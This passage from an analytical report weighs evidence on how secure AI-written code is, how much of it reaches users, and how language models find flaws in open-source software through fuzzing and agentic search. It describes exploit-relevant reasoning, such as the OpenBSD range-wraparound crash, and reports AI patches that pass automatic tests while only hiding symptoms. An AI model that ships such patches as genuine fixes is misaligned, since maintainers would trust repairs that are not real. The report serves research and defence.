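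The warnings vary a lot in importance. A third came from one rule, which flags build scripts that refer to someone else's component by a version tag its owner can move. An attacker who took over the component could point the tag at malicious code. This is a real risk, but it isn't a flaw in the program itself. Another warning concerned an agent-written script that inserted text into a system command, so anyone who controlled the text could run their own commands. Whether that is exploitable depends on who supplies the text, which the scanner can't determine.

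In the earlier version, vibe-coded commits also removed more warnings than human-only ones, 0.52 per thousand lines against 0.04. If an agent moves a suspicious function from one file to another, the comparison may count one warning removed and one introduced, even though the program's security hasn't changed. Subtracting removals from introductions leaves 0.24 for vibe coding and 0.04 for human-only code, still a sixfold difference.

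Wang and colleagues also examined more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They attributed over 75% of the flaws to people, but in every programming language they studied, AI's share of the flaws introduced was larger than its share of the flaws fixed. The gap ranged from 0.4 percentage points in Rust to 7.6 in C#. They also report that AI's repair rate was consistently higher than its introduction rate in 2022 and for most of 2023. They don't reconcile these findings, and because their classifier mislabels more than a quarter of human-written files, gaps of a few points are weak evidence either way.

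Apiiro, a company that sells application security software, reported in *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) that by June 2025 AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 security findings a month to the large companies' repositories it studied, ten times as many as in December 2024. It also reported that simple errors had become rarer, while design flaws and ways for users to gain extra privileges had become much more common. This roughly agrees with Theori's finding that agents tend to leave gaps in access control as applications grow.

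But the tenfold rise is in the number of findings, and the amount of AI-generated code was also growing quickly. The "4x" in the title can't correct for this, because it compares the output of developers who use AI with that of those who don't, whereas the "10x" compares two months. Without the number of AI-written lines in each month, we can't tell whether flaw density rose or fell.

### Studies that find it no worse

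*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with human ones, using AIDev data from December 2024 to July 2025. The human pull requests came from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) that had also received pull requests from agents. Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 Python, JavaScript or TypeScript pull requests for text patterns associated with eight classes of weakness. He calls the matches "smells" because a pattern can't confirm a flaw.

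At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Passwords and keys left in the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, and code that runs arbitrary text as a program appeared in 0.2% and 0.8%, respectively. None of the eight classes of smell was significantly more common in the agents' code as a whole. But the catalogue has no pattern for a missing permission check, so the study can't show whether agents make that mistake more often.

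Codex produced nearly 60% of the agents' analysed pull requests, so the combined figure mostly describes one product. Only 2.5% of Codex's pull requests contained a smell, compared with 9.5% of Claude Code's, which is about twice the human rate. Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's, so they could contain smells more often and still have fewer per line. Kraishan compared smells per line using a test that ranks pull requests from lowest to highest. But more than 90% of pull requests in every group had no smell, so the ranking depends almost entirely on whether a pull request had any, and the test does little to correct for size.

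He also looked for reverts, in which developers undo a change. Within 90 days, a revert affected the main file of 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The other three agents' rates did not differ significantly from people's. These percentages are probably too high for every group, because some reverts may have undone a different change to the same file.

Khosravani and Mockus counted reverts of individual commits and found much lower rates. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, another coding tool, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had a higher revert rate than people, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%.

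They also used a rough version of SZZ to test whether AI commits lead to later bugs. For each bug fix that a person made, they checked whether AI had written the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the share of fixes that followed an AI commit by AI's share of all commits in the project. For example, if AI wrote 10% of the commits but only 3.3% of the fixes followed an AI commit, the ratio would be 0.33. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. All three are well below 1, so AI commits preceded bug fixes less often than chance would predict.

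The researchers call this their weakest evidence. Their data lacked between 15% and 46% of the later commits, so the commit that appeared to come just before a fix often didn't. They compared the rough version with ordinary SZZ on 357 cases, and in 99% of them the two methods agreed on whether the earlier commit was AI's or a person's. But ordinary SZZ attributed the commit to AI in only 1.1% of those cases, so a method that always attributed it to a person would have agreed almost as often.

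Counting only fixes made by people may also make AI-written code look less flawed than it is. A developer who writes a feature with Claude Code will probably use Claude Code to fix it too, and the count excludes those fixes. In these projects, 55% of Claude Code's commits had messages with bug-fix keywords, compared with 42% of people's.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests were no more likely than people's to introduce bugs, and in some comparisons they were less likely, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two groups are equal, and a study of ordinary bugs is weak evidence about rarer security flaws. Codex again supplied most of the agents'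 pull requests in the wider dataset.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by AI agents in the AIDev data, about 4% of the agents' total. Projects took longer to review these than other agent pull requests and accepted them less often. Reviewers apparently look harder at changes that are openly about security. A flaw like MyTube's may not get the same attention, because it is introduced in a change to an ordinary feature such as passkey login.

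### Counting disclosed flaws

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar counts published vulnerabilities, which are much closer to exploitable flaws than warnings or ordinary bugs are. Much like SZZ, it takes a published advisory, finds the commit that fixed the flaw and traces the changed lines to an earlier commit. If that earlier commit has an AI tool's signature, a language model checks whether the commit caused the flaw. The Radar attributed six of the CVEs disclosed in January 2026 to AI tools, 15 in February and 35 in March.

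The Radar loses cases at each step, because it detects a flaw only if somebody has found and published it, the fix is public, the tracing reaches the right commit, and the signature has survived. Zhao has estimated that the true number is five to ten times what the Radar detects. The gap may be larger in some projects. His group could tie only about 20 of OpenClaw's more than 300 advisories to AI, although the program appears to be heavily vibe-coded.

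The Radar's count rose almost sixfold in two months, but AI was also writing much more of the code, so the rise doesn't show that AI code was getting worse. Khosravani and Mockus found that in projects with at least one signed AI commit, AI's share of commits rose roughly fourfold, from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, although many of the flaws disclosed in March must have entered their projects earlier. The count also rises when developers switch from a tool that leaves no signature to one that signs its commits, even if AI writes the same amount of code.

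With numbers this small, a single project can also change the trend. OpenClaw became popular in early 2026 and attracted many security researchers. If most of its 20 or so attributed flaws fell in those three months, it supplied about a third of the Radar's total of 56. To estimate whether AI code is riskier, the Radar would need to compare the number of flaws per signed AI commit with the number per human commit in the same projects.

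### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ less when the comparison is limited to one tool. Claude Code appears in most of the studies and accounts for 69% of the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected.

| Measure | Claude Code | People |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner warnings per 1,000 lines (Baumann and colleagues, vibe coding with all agents) | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Pull requests with a security smell (Kraishan) | 9.5% | 4.6% |
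| Merged pull requests with a later revert to the main file (Kraishan) | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Commits reverted (Khosravani and Mockus) | 1.1% | 1.6% |

Claude Code does worse than people on both counts of warnings but about the same or better on both counts of reverts. Developers usually revert a change because something stopped working, and insecure code often works. Low revert rates are therefore good evidence that agents write working code, but very weak evidence that the code is secure. MyTube's users, for example, could log in with a passkey as intended, so nobody had a reason to undo the change until someone noticed that strangers could register a passkey too.

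Warnings are more relevant here, but many are not exploitable flaws, as Theori's tests showed. The ratio of warnings in AI-written code to those in human-written code would match the ratio of real flaws only if the same share of warnings were real in both, and none of these studies tested that.

The samples also contain different kinds of work. The pull-request studies mostly cover Codex in popular projects, while SWE-chat mostly covers Claude Code among enthusiasts. Khosravani and Mockus found that the same agent does different work in different settings. New features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests that stated a type and 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% and 46%, respectively. A new feature gives a programmer many more chances to forget a permission check than a small repair does, so part of any difference between agents and people may come from the tasks they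 get.

Review probably matters as well. A pull request to a popular project needs a maintainer's approval, but a developer who vibe-codes a personal project can commit whatever the agent produces. In vibe-coding sessions, people kept 65% of the lines the agent wrote, compared with 56% when they wrote part of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Even an approved pull request may not have been read carefully. Kraishan found review records for only 5% of Codex's pull requests and 51% of Copilot's.

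The evidence therefore fits the view that AI-written code that people commit with little review has more security weaknesses per line than code they write themselves, while agents' contributions to well-run projects are about as secure as human ones. The first claim relies mainly on SWE-chat, whose estimate more than halved between versions and may depend on a few very large commits. The second relies on simple text patterns and on agents from before August 2025.

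### A study that could settle the comparison

An experiment could remove most of these problems. Researchers would take real tasks from the backlogs of production projects and randomly decide whether the developer may use a coding agent for each one. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used this design in 2025 to measure how fast developers worked, so it is feasible. The projects would review and merge the changes as usual. Security experts who didn't know which changes involved AI would search them for flaws and confirm each flaw with a working attack.

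Randomly assigning tasks would stop developers from giving agents the easier or riskier ones. The researchers should count flaws per completed task as well as per line, because agents may write more lines for the same job. They could also assign some changes to normal review and others to quick approval, to measure how much of the difference depends on review.

The main obstacle is the amount of expert work. If 2% of tasks done without AI and 4% of those done with it left an exploitable flaw, researchers would need about 1,140 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and experts would have to attack the code from every task. An easier study could audit existing commits with session logs, matched by project, type of task and size. It couldn't rule out that developers choose agents for different work, but it would show whether the extra warnings in vibe-coded commits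 are flaws that an attacker could use.

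## How much more code is written and how much reaches users

Even a perfect comparison of flaw density in AI-written and human-written code would not show how fast exploitable vulnerabilities reach users, because some new code is never released or used, and attackers can't reach every flaw in the rest.

Suppose a company without AI writes and releases 100,000 lines of code a year, with one flaw per thousand lines, and attackers can reach a fifth of the flaws. It adds 20 exploitable flaws a year. With AI, it writes 200,000 lines with the same density of flaws. It releases only 40,000 of the extra lines, because the rest are prototypes, and customers install programs containing 30,000 of those. Those 30,000 lines contain 30 flaws, and attackers can reach six. The company writes twice as much code but adds 26 exploitable flaws a year, 30% more than before. If the extra programs were public websites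 where attackers could reach half the flaws, it would add 35 a year, 75% more than without AI.

Nobody would have written the extra lines in this example by hand. When AI writes code that a person would otherwise have written, only the difference in density matters:

change in inflow = *A* × *d*<sub>AI</sub> + *R* × (*d*<sub>AI</sub> − *d*<sub>human</sub>),

where *A* is the released code that exists only because of AI, *R* is the released code that AI wrote in a person's place, both in thousands of lines, and each *d* is the number of exploitable flaws per thousand lines. If AI writes more carefully than people, the second term is negative, but the first is positive unless AI makes no mistakes at all.

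### From lines to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used public GitHub records and confidential Microsoft data to study more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. It compared how much each developer's output had changed 21 to 30 weeks later. The table separates autocomplete, agents that work while a developer supervises them, and agents that work alone.

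| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | counted as zero | +30% |

The paper's headline figures, 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, are the sums for commits and releases. They combine autocomplete results from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 with agent results from people who adopted agents in 2025. They are also averages of individual developers' percentage increases. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and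 by 62% among the most active, so total output probably rose by less than the table suggests.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing and testing. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and people do no extra work, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

(*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + 1 − *θ*)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

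*θ* measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can substitute for human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which give *ρ* = −3. With these values, doubling the lines of code raises output at the next stage by 43% and releases, five stages later, by only 8%. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. The researchers call the model highly stylized, and supervised agents do better than it predicts at the middle stages because they also help with later work. If AI takes over more of the reviewing and testing, a larger share of the extra code will reach users.

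The 30% figure measures growth in the number of releases, and a release can contain any amount of code. If developers publish 20% more often but put three times as much new code in each release, they ship 3.6 times as much code. But many of the extra lines may have gone into projects that nobody releases. The release figures also exclude anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting the tool, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. This leaves out people who published their first program with AI's help. Only 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters in the commit analysis were included in the release analysis.

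### One company's attempt to double its output

A company can put code into use without publishing a release on GitHub. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

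Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests each active developer opened per month rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own target, rose to 2.31 times their earlier level. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, since output might have grown anyway. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18% over the whole period after adoption, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

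The company sells an online service, so merged code presumably reaches customers without their installing anything. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. If the number of flaws per line stayed the same, the inflow of flaws probably rose by more than 46%. Some of the extra lines may just be wordier code for the same feature, though, and those might contain fewer mistakes per line.

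Human review also became less of a bottleneck. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated AI review covered 84%, up from about 19%. Reverts did not become more common, but they are a poor guide to security. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

### Code that AI adds and code that it replaces

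By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-made, or about 40 of the 44.3 that the average developer opened in April 2026. Dividing 44.3 by 1.46, the estimated multiple by which AI raised output, suggests that the developer would have opened about 30 without AI. By this estimate, AI added roughly 14 pull requests and wrote another 26 that people would otherwise have written. If AI and human code were equally flawed, only the 14 extra pull requests would increase the number of new vulnerabilities.

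Google and Anthropic, which both sell coding tools, report the share of their own code that AI writes. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Even if accurate, these shares don't measure how much code AI has added, because a company could report 80% when its engineers would otherwise have written the same programs by hand.

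Outside measurements are lower, but they miss a lot of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period, across projects from 224 organisations and prominent developers working on AI. Many tools leave no trace, so 17% is a minimum. It is also a share of pull requests, while Anthropic's 80% is a share of code, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic is exaggerating.

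### New applications and their users

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New Android apps had been declining for years and recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. But the new apps' total usage in their first three months did not increase in any of the three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

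Flat usage limits the number of people an attacker could harm through these apps, though an app with five users can still expose all five people's data. The number of flawed apps in use may also have grown. If 21% of 40,000 new apps a month found an audience before and 14% of 100,000 do now, that number has risen from 8,400 a month to 14,000.

The study leaves out business software and tools such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve people who aren't developers. Khosravani and Mockus found Replit's configuration file in 318,745 public projects in their December 2024 data. The file shows only that somebody set the project up for Replit, not that AI wrote the code, that the application is online or that it has a flaw.

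The OpenClaw scans confirmed that thousands of copies were reachable from the public internet, but the flaws in them were only suspected. To confirm a flaw, a researcher would have to attack a stranger's machine or get the owner's permission to test it. The scans also covered only one program, so they can't show what share of AI-built applications are vulnerable. To measure that, researchers would need a random sample of such applications and permission to attack them.

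### Translating and deleting old code

A translation from one programming language to another looks like a burst of new code in volume statistics, but it may remove more flaws than it adds. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and kept having to fix memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it, so he has an interest in the result.

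Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each file, and two others then looked for mistakes in the translation. In one case, a reviewing copy that saw only the change caught code that Rust's compiler had accepted but that would have freed the same memory twice. The finished version had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do this by hand, and says the team would never have attempted it. Any flaws the translation removed or added are therefore effects of using AI.

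Rust prevents many memory errors, but about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of Rust's safety rules. Bun also still relies on libraries written in C and C++. The translation kept the old program's behaviour as closely as possible, so a permission check missing from the Zig code would probably be missing from the Rust code too.

The team has found and fixed 19 new mistakes. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the Zig version updated a list inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, which removed the update too. The program worked in developers' test builds but would have failed in some cases once released.

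In another case, the translation from Zig to Rust exposed an old flaw and made it less dangerous. Claude had left in a temporary value that made a table of file names much too small. Large projects filled the table and triggered a mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written outside the table's memory, which attackers can sometimes exploit, but the Rust version stopped with an error. A crash is usually less serious than corrupted memory, though it can still be a security problem if a visitor can trigger it on a server.

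Two days after the merge, Bun's team fixed 36 reachable security issues, according to *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), an outside summary of the project's commits. The summary doesn't specify whether these were old flaws, new ones or both. Sumner also reports 128 fixed bugs, but these include memory leaks and miscoloured help text, so subtracting the 19 new mistakes would not give the net change in security flaws.

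The translated code soon reached users. Anthropic put it into Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026) supports this by reporting an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy. Bun (2026) announced the general release on 20 August. Prisma, a company that runs the new version in production, found that it behaved better than the old one but says the unsafe code still needs auditing and the translated code needs review.

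Deleting old code also removes its flaws, unless equally flawed code replaces it. There is little sign of such deletion at the company He and colleagues studied, where the code base grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. AI adoption raised developers' output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the extra work therefore seems to have gone into newer code, and the older code and its flaws seem to have largely stayed in place.

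## How language models find flaws in open-source software

Language models now help find flaws in old code in two ways. In AI-assisted fuzzing, a model writes the small programs that a fuzzer needs to test code. In agentic search, a model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a flaw, runs tools to test it and repeats. Most published results come from open-source software, where outsiders can read the code and check at least some of the claims.

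### Helping fuzzers reach more code

A fuzzer can't test a software library by itself, because a library does nothing until another program calls one of its functions. Somebody has to write a fuzz target, a short program that passes the fuzzer's generated inputs to a chosen function. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, can test only the code that its targets reach. When Google first had a language model write targets, it estimated that doing the same work by hand for every OSS-Fuzz project would take several years (Google, 2023).

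The process now has five steps:

1. The software picks a function that leads to a lot of other code, little of which existing targets have tested.
2. The model drafts a target, using the function's definition, the places where the project calls it and the project's own tests.
3. A compiler tries to build the target. If it fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.
4. The fuzzer runs the target briefly, and the model corrects obvious mistakes in it.
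5. The fuzzer runs the corrected target for longer, and the model sorts the crashes by cause.

Crashes have to be sorted because a fuzz target may cause one by giving the library something that no real program would, and such a crash isn't evidence of a flaw. In 2023 the model only drafted and compiled targets. By November 2024 it could also run them and sort the crashes, but people still had to repair the flaws.

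Google (2024) reported that AI-written fuzz targets had reached more than 370,000 additional lines in 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, the tested code grew from 77 lines to 5,434. The new targets uncovered 26 previously unknown flaws. According to SC Media, most were out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory outside the block it should be using. The best-known flaw was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. Google thinks the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that existing human-written targets could not have found it.

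OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 flaws in eight years, an average of about 2,000 every year and a half. In about a year and a half of development, the AI-written fuzz targets found 26 more, a little over 1% as many. But the projects they tested had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours, so most of the easily found flaws were gone. In October 2025, Google's page for the tool that writes these targets listed 30 bugs, so either progress had been slow or the list was out of date.

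A fuzzer can run a line of code and still miss a flaw in it, because the line can behave differently under different settings or after different events, and the fuzzer tries only some of the combinations. One of the 26 flaws was in cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, in a function that a human-written fuzz target already tested. Fuzzers are also unlikely to generate an input that must be both large and very specific. Mozilla describes a Firefox flaw that fuzzers had missed for years. It appeared only in tables with more than 65,535 rows, because the browser stored a row count in too few bits.

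A fuzzer also needs a visible failure, usually a crash. If it had sent MyTube a stranger's passkey, the server would have registered the passkey and kept running, and the fuzzer would have recorded nothing unusual. In a subtler case, the part of Firefox that displays web pages could send any image to a more privileged part for decoding. This doesn't cause a crash, and the image does no harm unless the decoder also has a flaw. To see the problem, a searcher has to know which parts of the browser should trust which.

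### Reading code and testing a suspicion

Carlini and colleagues describe a fairly simple procedure for agentic search. They put a copy of the project in a container isolated from the internet and have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles logins or reads raw data from the internet gets a 5. Beginning with the highest-rated files, they then start many copies of the model on different files so that the copies don't all report the same flaw. They essentially prompt the model to find a security vulnerability in the program.

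Each copy of the model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw and runs the program to test it, sometimes with a debugger or extra logging. It then either reports that it found nothing or gives steps for reproducing the failure. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model also looks at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody addressed. Programmers often make the same mistake in several places and correct only the one that somebody reported.

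The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is a good example of what a model can find by reading code. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, some pieces can go missing. The receiver reports which ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each reported range was valid but didn't check the start, which was usually harmless. Mythos Preview found a second mistake in the code that updates the list. If one report both removed the only gap and added a new one, the program would try to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine would crash.

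That combination seemed impossible, because the start of the range would have to lie both before the gap and after all the data reported so far. But these position numbers wrap round to zero after reaching their maximum. Because nothing checked the start, an attacker could set it so far out of bounds that both comparisons came out true. Random inputs would very rarely meet all these conditions, but someone who has noticed the missing check can work out the conditions and run the program to test their reasoning. OpenBSD's developers have since patched the flaw, which let attackers crash machines remotely.

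Running the program is also the main defence against false reports. In Mozilla's early experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked for flaws only by reading code, and they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla credits later improvement to better models and better harnesses, the software that lets a model create and run tests. For memory errors, the tool AddressSanitizer stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. A well-written explanation of an imaginary flaw might convince a tired maintainer, but it doesn't affect the result of this check.

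Carlini and colleagues add two more filters. A fresh copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting, which screens out flaws that would affect almost nobody. Human contractors then check the most severe reports before Anthropic sends them to maintainers.

Even a reproducible failure may not be exploitable on its own. When Mozilla's system looks for ways to escape the browser's sandbox, it may alter the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox, to imitate an attacker who has already taken over that code. This is a sensible way to test the sandbox, but a real attacker would first need a second flaw to take over the code inside it.

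In 2024, Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, an early sign that language models could find flaws in well-tested software. The flaw was a stack buffer underflow, in which a program uses memory just before the start of the correct block, and Google considered it exploitable. A single success can't show how often the method works or how many false reports come with each real one.

### DARPA's competition

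Researchers who plant flaws in software can count how many a search misses, which they can't do with ordinary software. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams built systems that searched real open-source projects in C and Java for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had inserted 63 flaws into these projects. Together the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), though no single system found all 54. In the semifinal a year earlier, the combined figures were 37% and 25%.

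Many of the flaws didn't require a language model. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects and found 34 of the 63. The fuzzer had an easier task than the teams' systems, because the researchers ran it only on fuzz targets that led to a planted flaw. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The teams' systems found 22 that it missed, including 14 in Java, and Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models. Some of these flaws could be triggered only by an input in a strict format, such as a PDF containing a particular kind of form. Others were in code that runs after a step like decompression, which scrambles the effect of the fuzzer's random changes to the input. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had been given a recent code change as well as the project, which narrowed the search.

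Zhang and colleagues don't attribute Team Atlanta's win mainly to AI, though several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the team. Team Atlanta's system gained much of its lead after the second- and third-placed systems had stopped working. The researchers estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

The seven teams in DARPA's AIxCC spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws and the 18 real ones that DARPA counted gives about $5,000 per distinct flaw, including the work on patches. A defender who ran only one of the systems would spend less but also find fewer flaws. DARPA's average cost of about $152 per task is much lower because its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a success as any accepted proof of a flaw, patch, judgement of somebody else's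 report, or bundle linking these. One flaw could therefore account for several successes, and all seven teams could succeed on the same flaw.

In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 real flaws, meaning ones the organisers hadn't planted, and 11 patches, all for Java code. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which the systems had patched 12. The higher number probably includes flaws confirmed after the event.

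### Patches that pass the tests

The competition also produced some of the best evidence on whether AI can repair the flaws it finds. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple patching agents a working demonstration of each planted flaw and three attempts to repair it. One agent was Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other specialised in security patches. To pass the automatic checks, a patched program had to build, withstand the demonstration and pass the project's own tests. Two people then read the patches that passed.

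| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Flaws with a patch that reviewers also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 of 63 |
| Security-specialised agent | 57 of 63 | 31 of 63 |

A maintainer who relied on the automatic checks would therefore have accepted faulty repairs for about a third of the flaws with Claude Code and 40% with the other agent. Some patches hid the symptom, for example by setting a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program would gradually use more of it. Generating all the patches cost about $340 in model fees, and checking them took two person-weeks.

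The competing systems patched 16 flaws that neither simple agent could, but missed nine that at least one of the agents repaired. Reviewers accepted 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of those from the runner-up, Trail of Bits, but only 32% of Theori's and 23% of those from a team called All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain. That team had vibe-coded more than 90% of its system, but the system still found several flaws that the ordinary fuzzer missed. Reviewers accepted all the patches from Shellphish, another finalist. This may be partly because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, and partly because it attempted easier repairs.

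DARPA then offered prizes for using the systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had won $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 in prize money per flaw, much more than $152, and it doesn't include the teams' own spending.

### From 112 reports to 14 serious flaws

Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic credited Claude Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 high-severity flaws in February 2026, and that a member of its team or an outside researcher had validated each one. The flaws were therefore confirmed, at least by Anthropic's standard, but Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, wondered whether the projects' maintainers agreed about their significance.

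Mozilla independently assessed the flaws that Anthropic reported in Firefox. CyberInsider's *Claude AI finds 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks of testing* describes how the researchers first had Opus 4.6 reproduce old Firefox flaws. It reproduced many, but published flaws may have been in its training data, so searching for new ones was a better test. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks.

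All 112 reports described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues. But Mozilla issued CVEs for only 22 and rated 14 of those high severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The other 90 or so were bugs without security consequences. The search could therefore be accurately described as having no false positives, even though only a fifth of its reports concerned security flaws and an eighth concerned high-severity ones.

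### Mythos Preview and Firefox

Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's internal tests. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. They graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused a few hundred crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the third and fourth, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs. More than nine in ten of Mythos Preview's attempts produced no crash, and about one in sixty of its crashes reached the top level.

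Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands more high- and critical-severity flaws, but most of these had not yet been confirmed. Human experts had reviewed 198 reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% and coming within one level of it in 98%. These percentages may not hold for the thousands of unreviewed findings, because Anthropic sends the findings it considers most severe to reviewers first.

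The searches were cheap given what they found. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, three of which the developers fixed in version 8.1. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives in the FFmpeg runs, because AddressSanitizer confirmed each crash. They believed the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack, so even a confirmed flaw that years of testing had missed may be of little use to attackers.

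Firefox is the best-documented case because Mozilla published both the severity ratings and the sources of its other fixes. After repairing the flaws Opus 4.6 had found, Mozilla's engineers built their own search system on top of their fuzzing infrastructure. They first watched single searches in a terminal and adjusted the instructions, then ran many searches at once, each on one file. The system also had to recognise duplicates of known bugs and pass new ones to the right engineers, and Mozilla says each project has to build this part for itself.

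Of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found and Firefox 150 fixed, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Its releases in April 2026 fixed 423 security bugs altogether:

| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same system with other models | about 37 |
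| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

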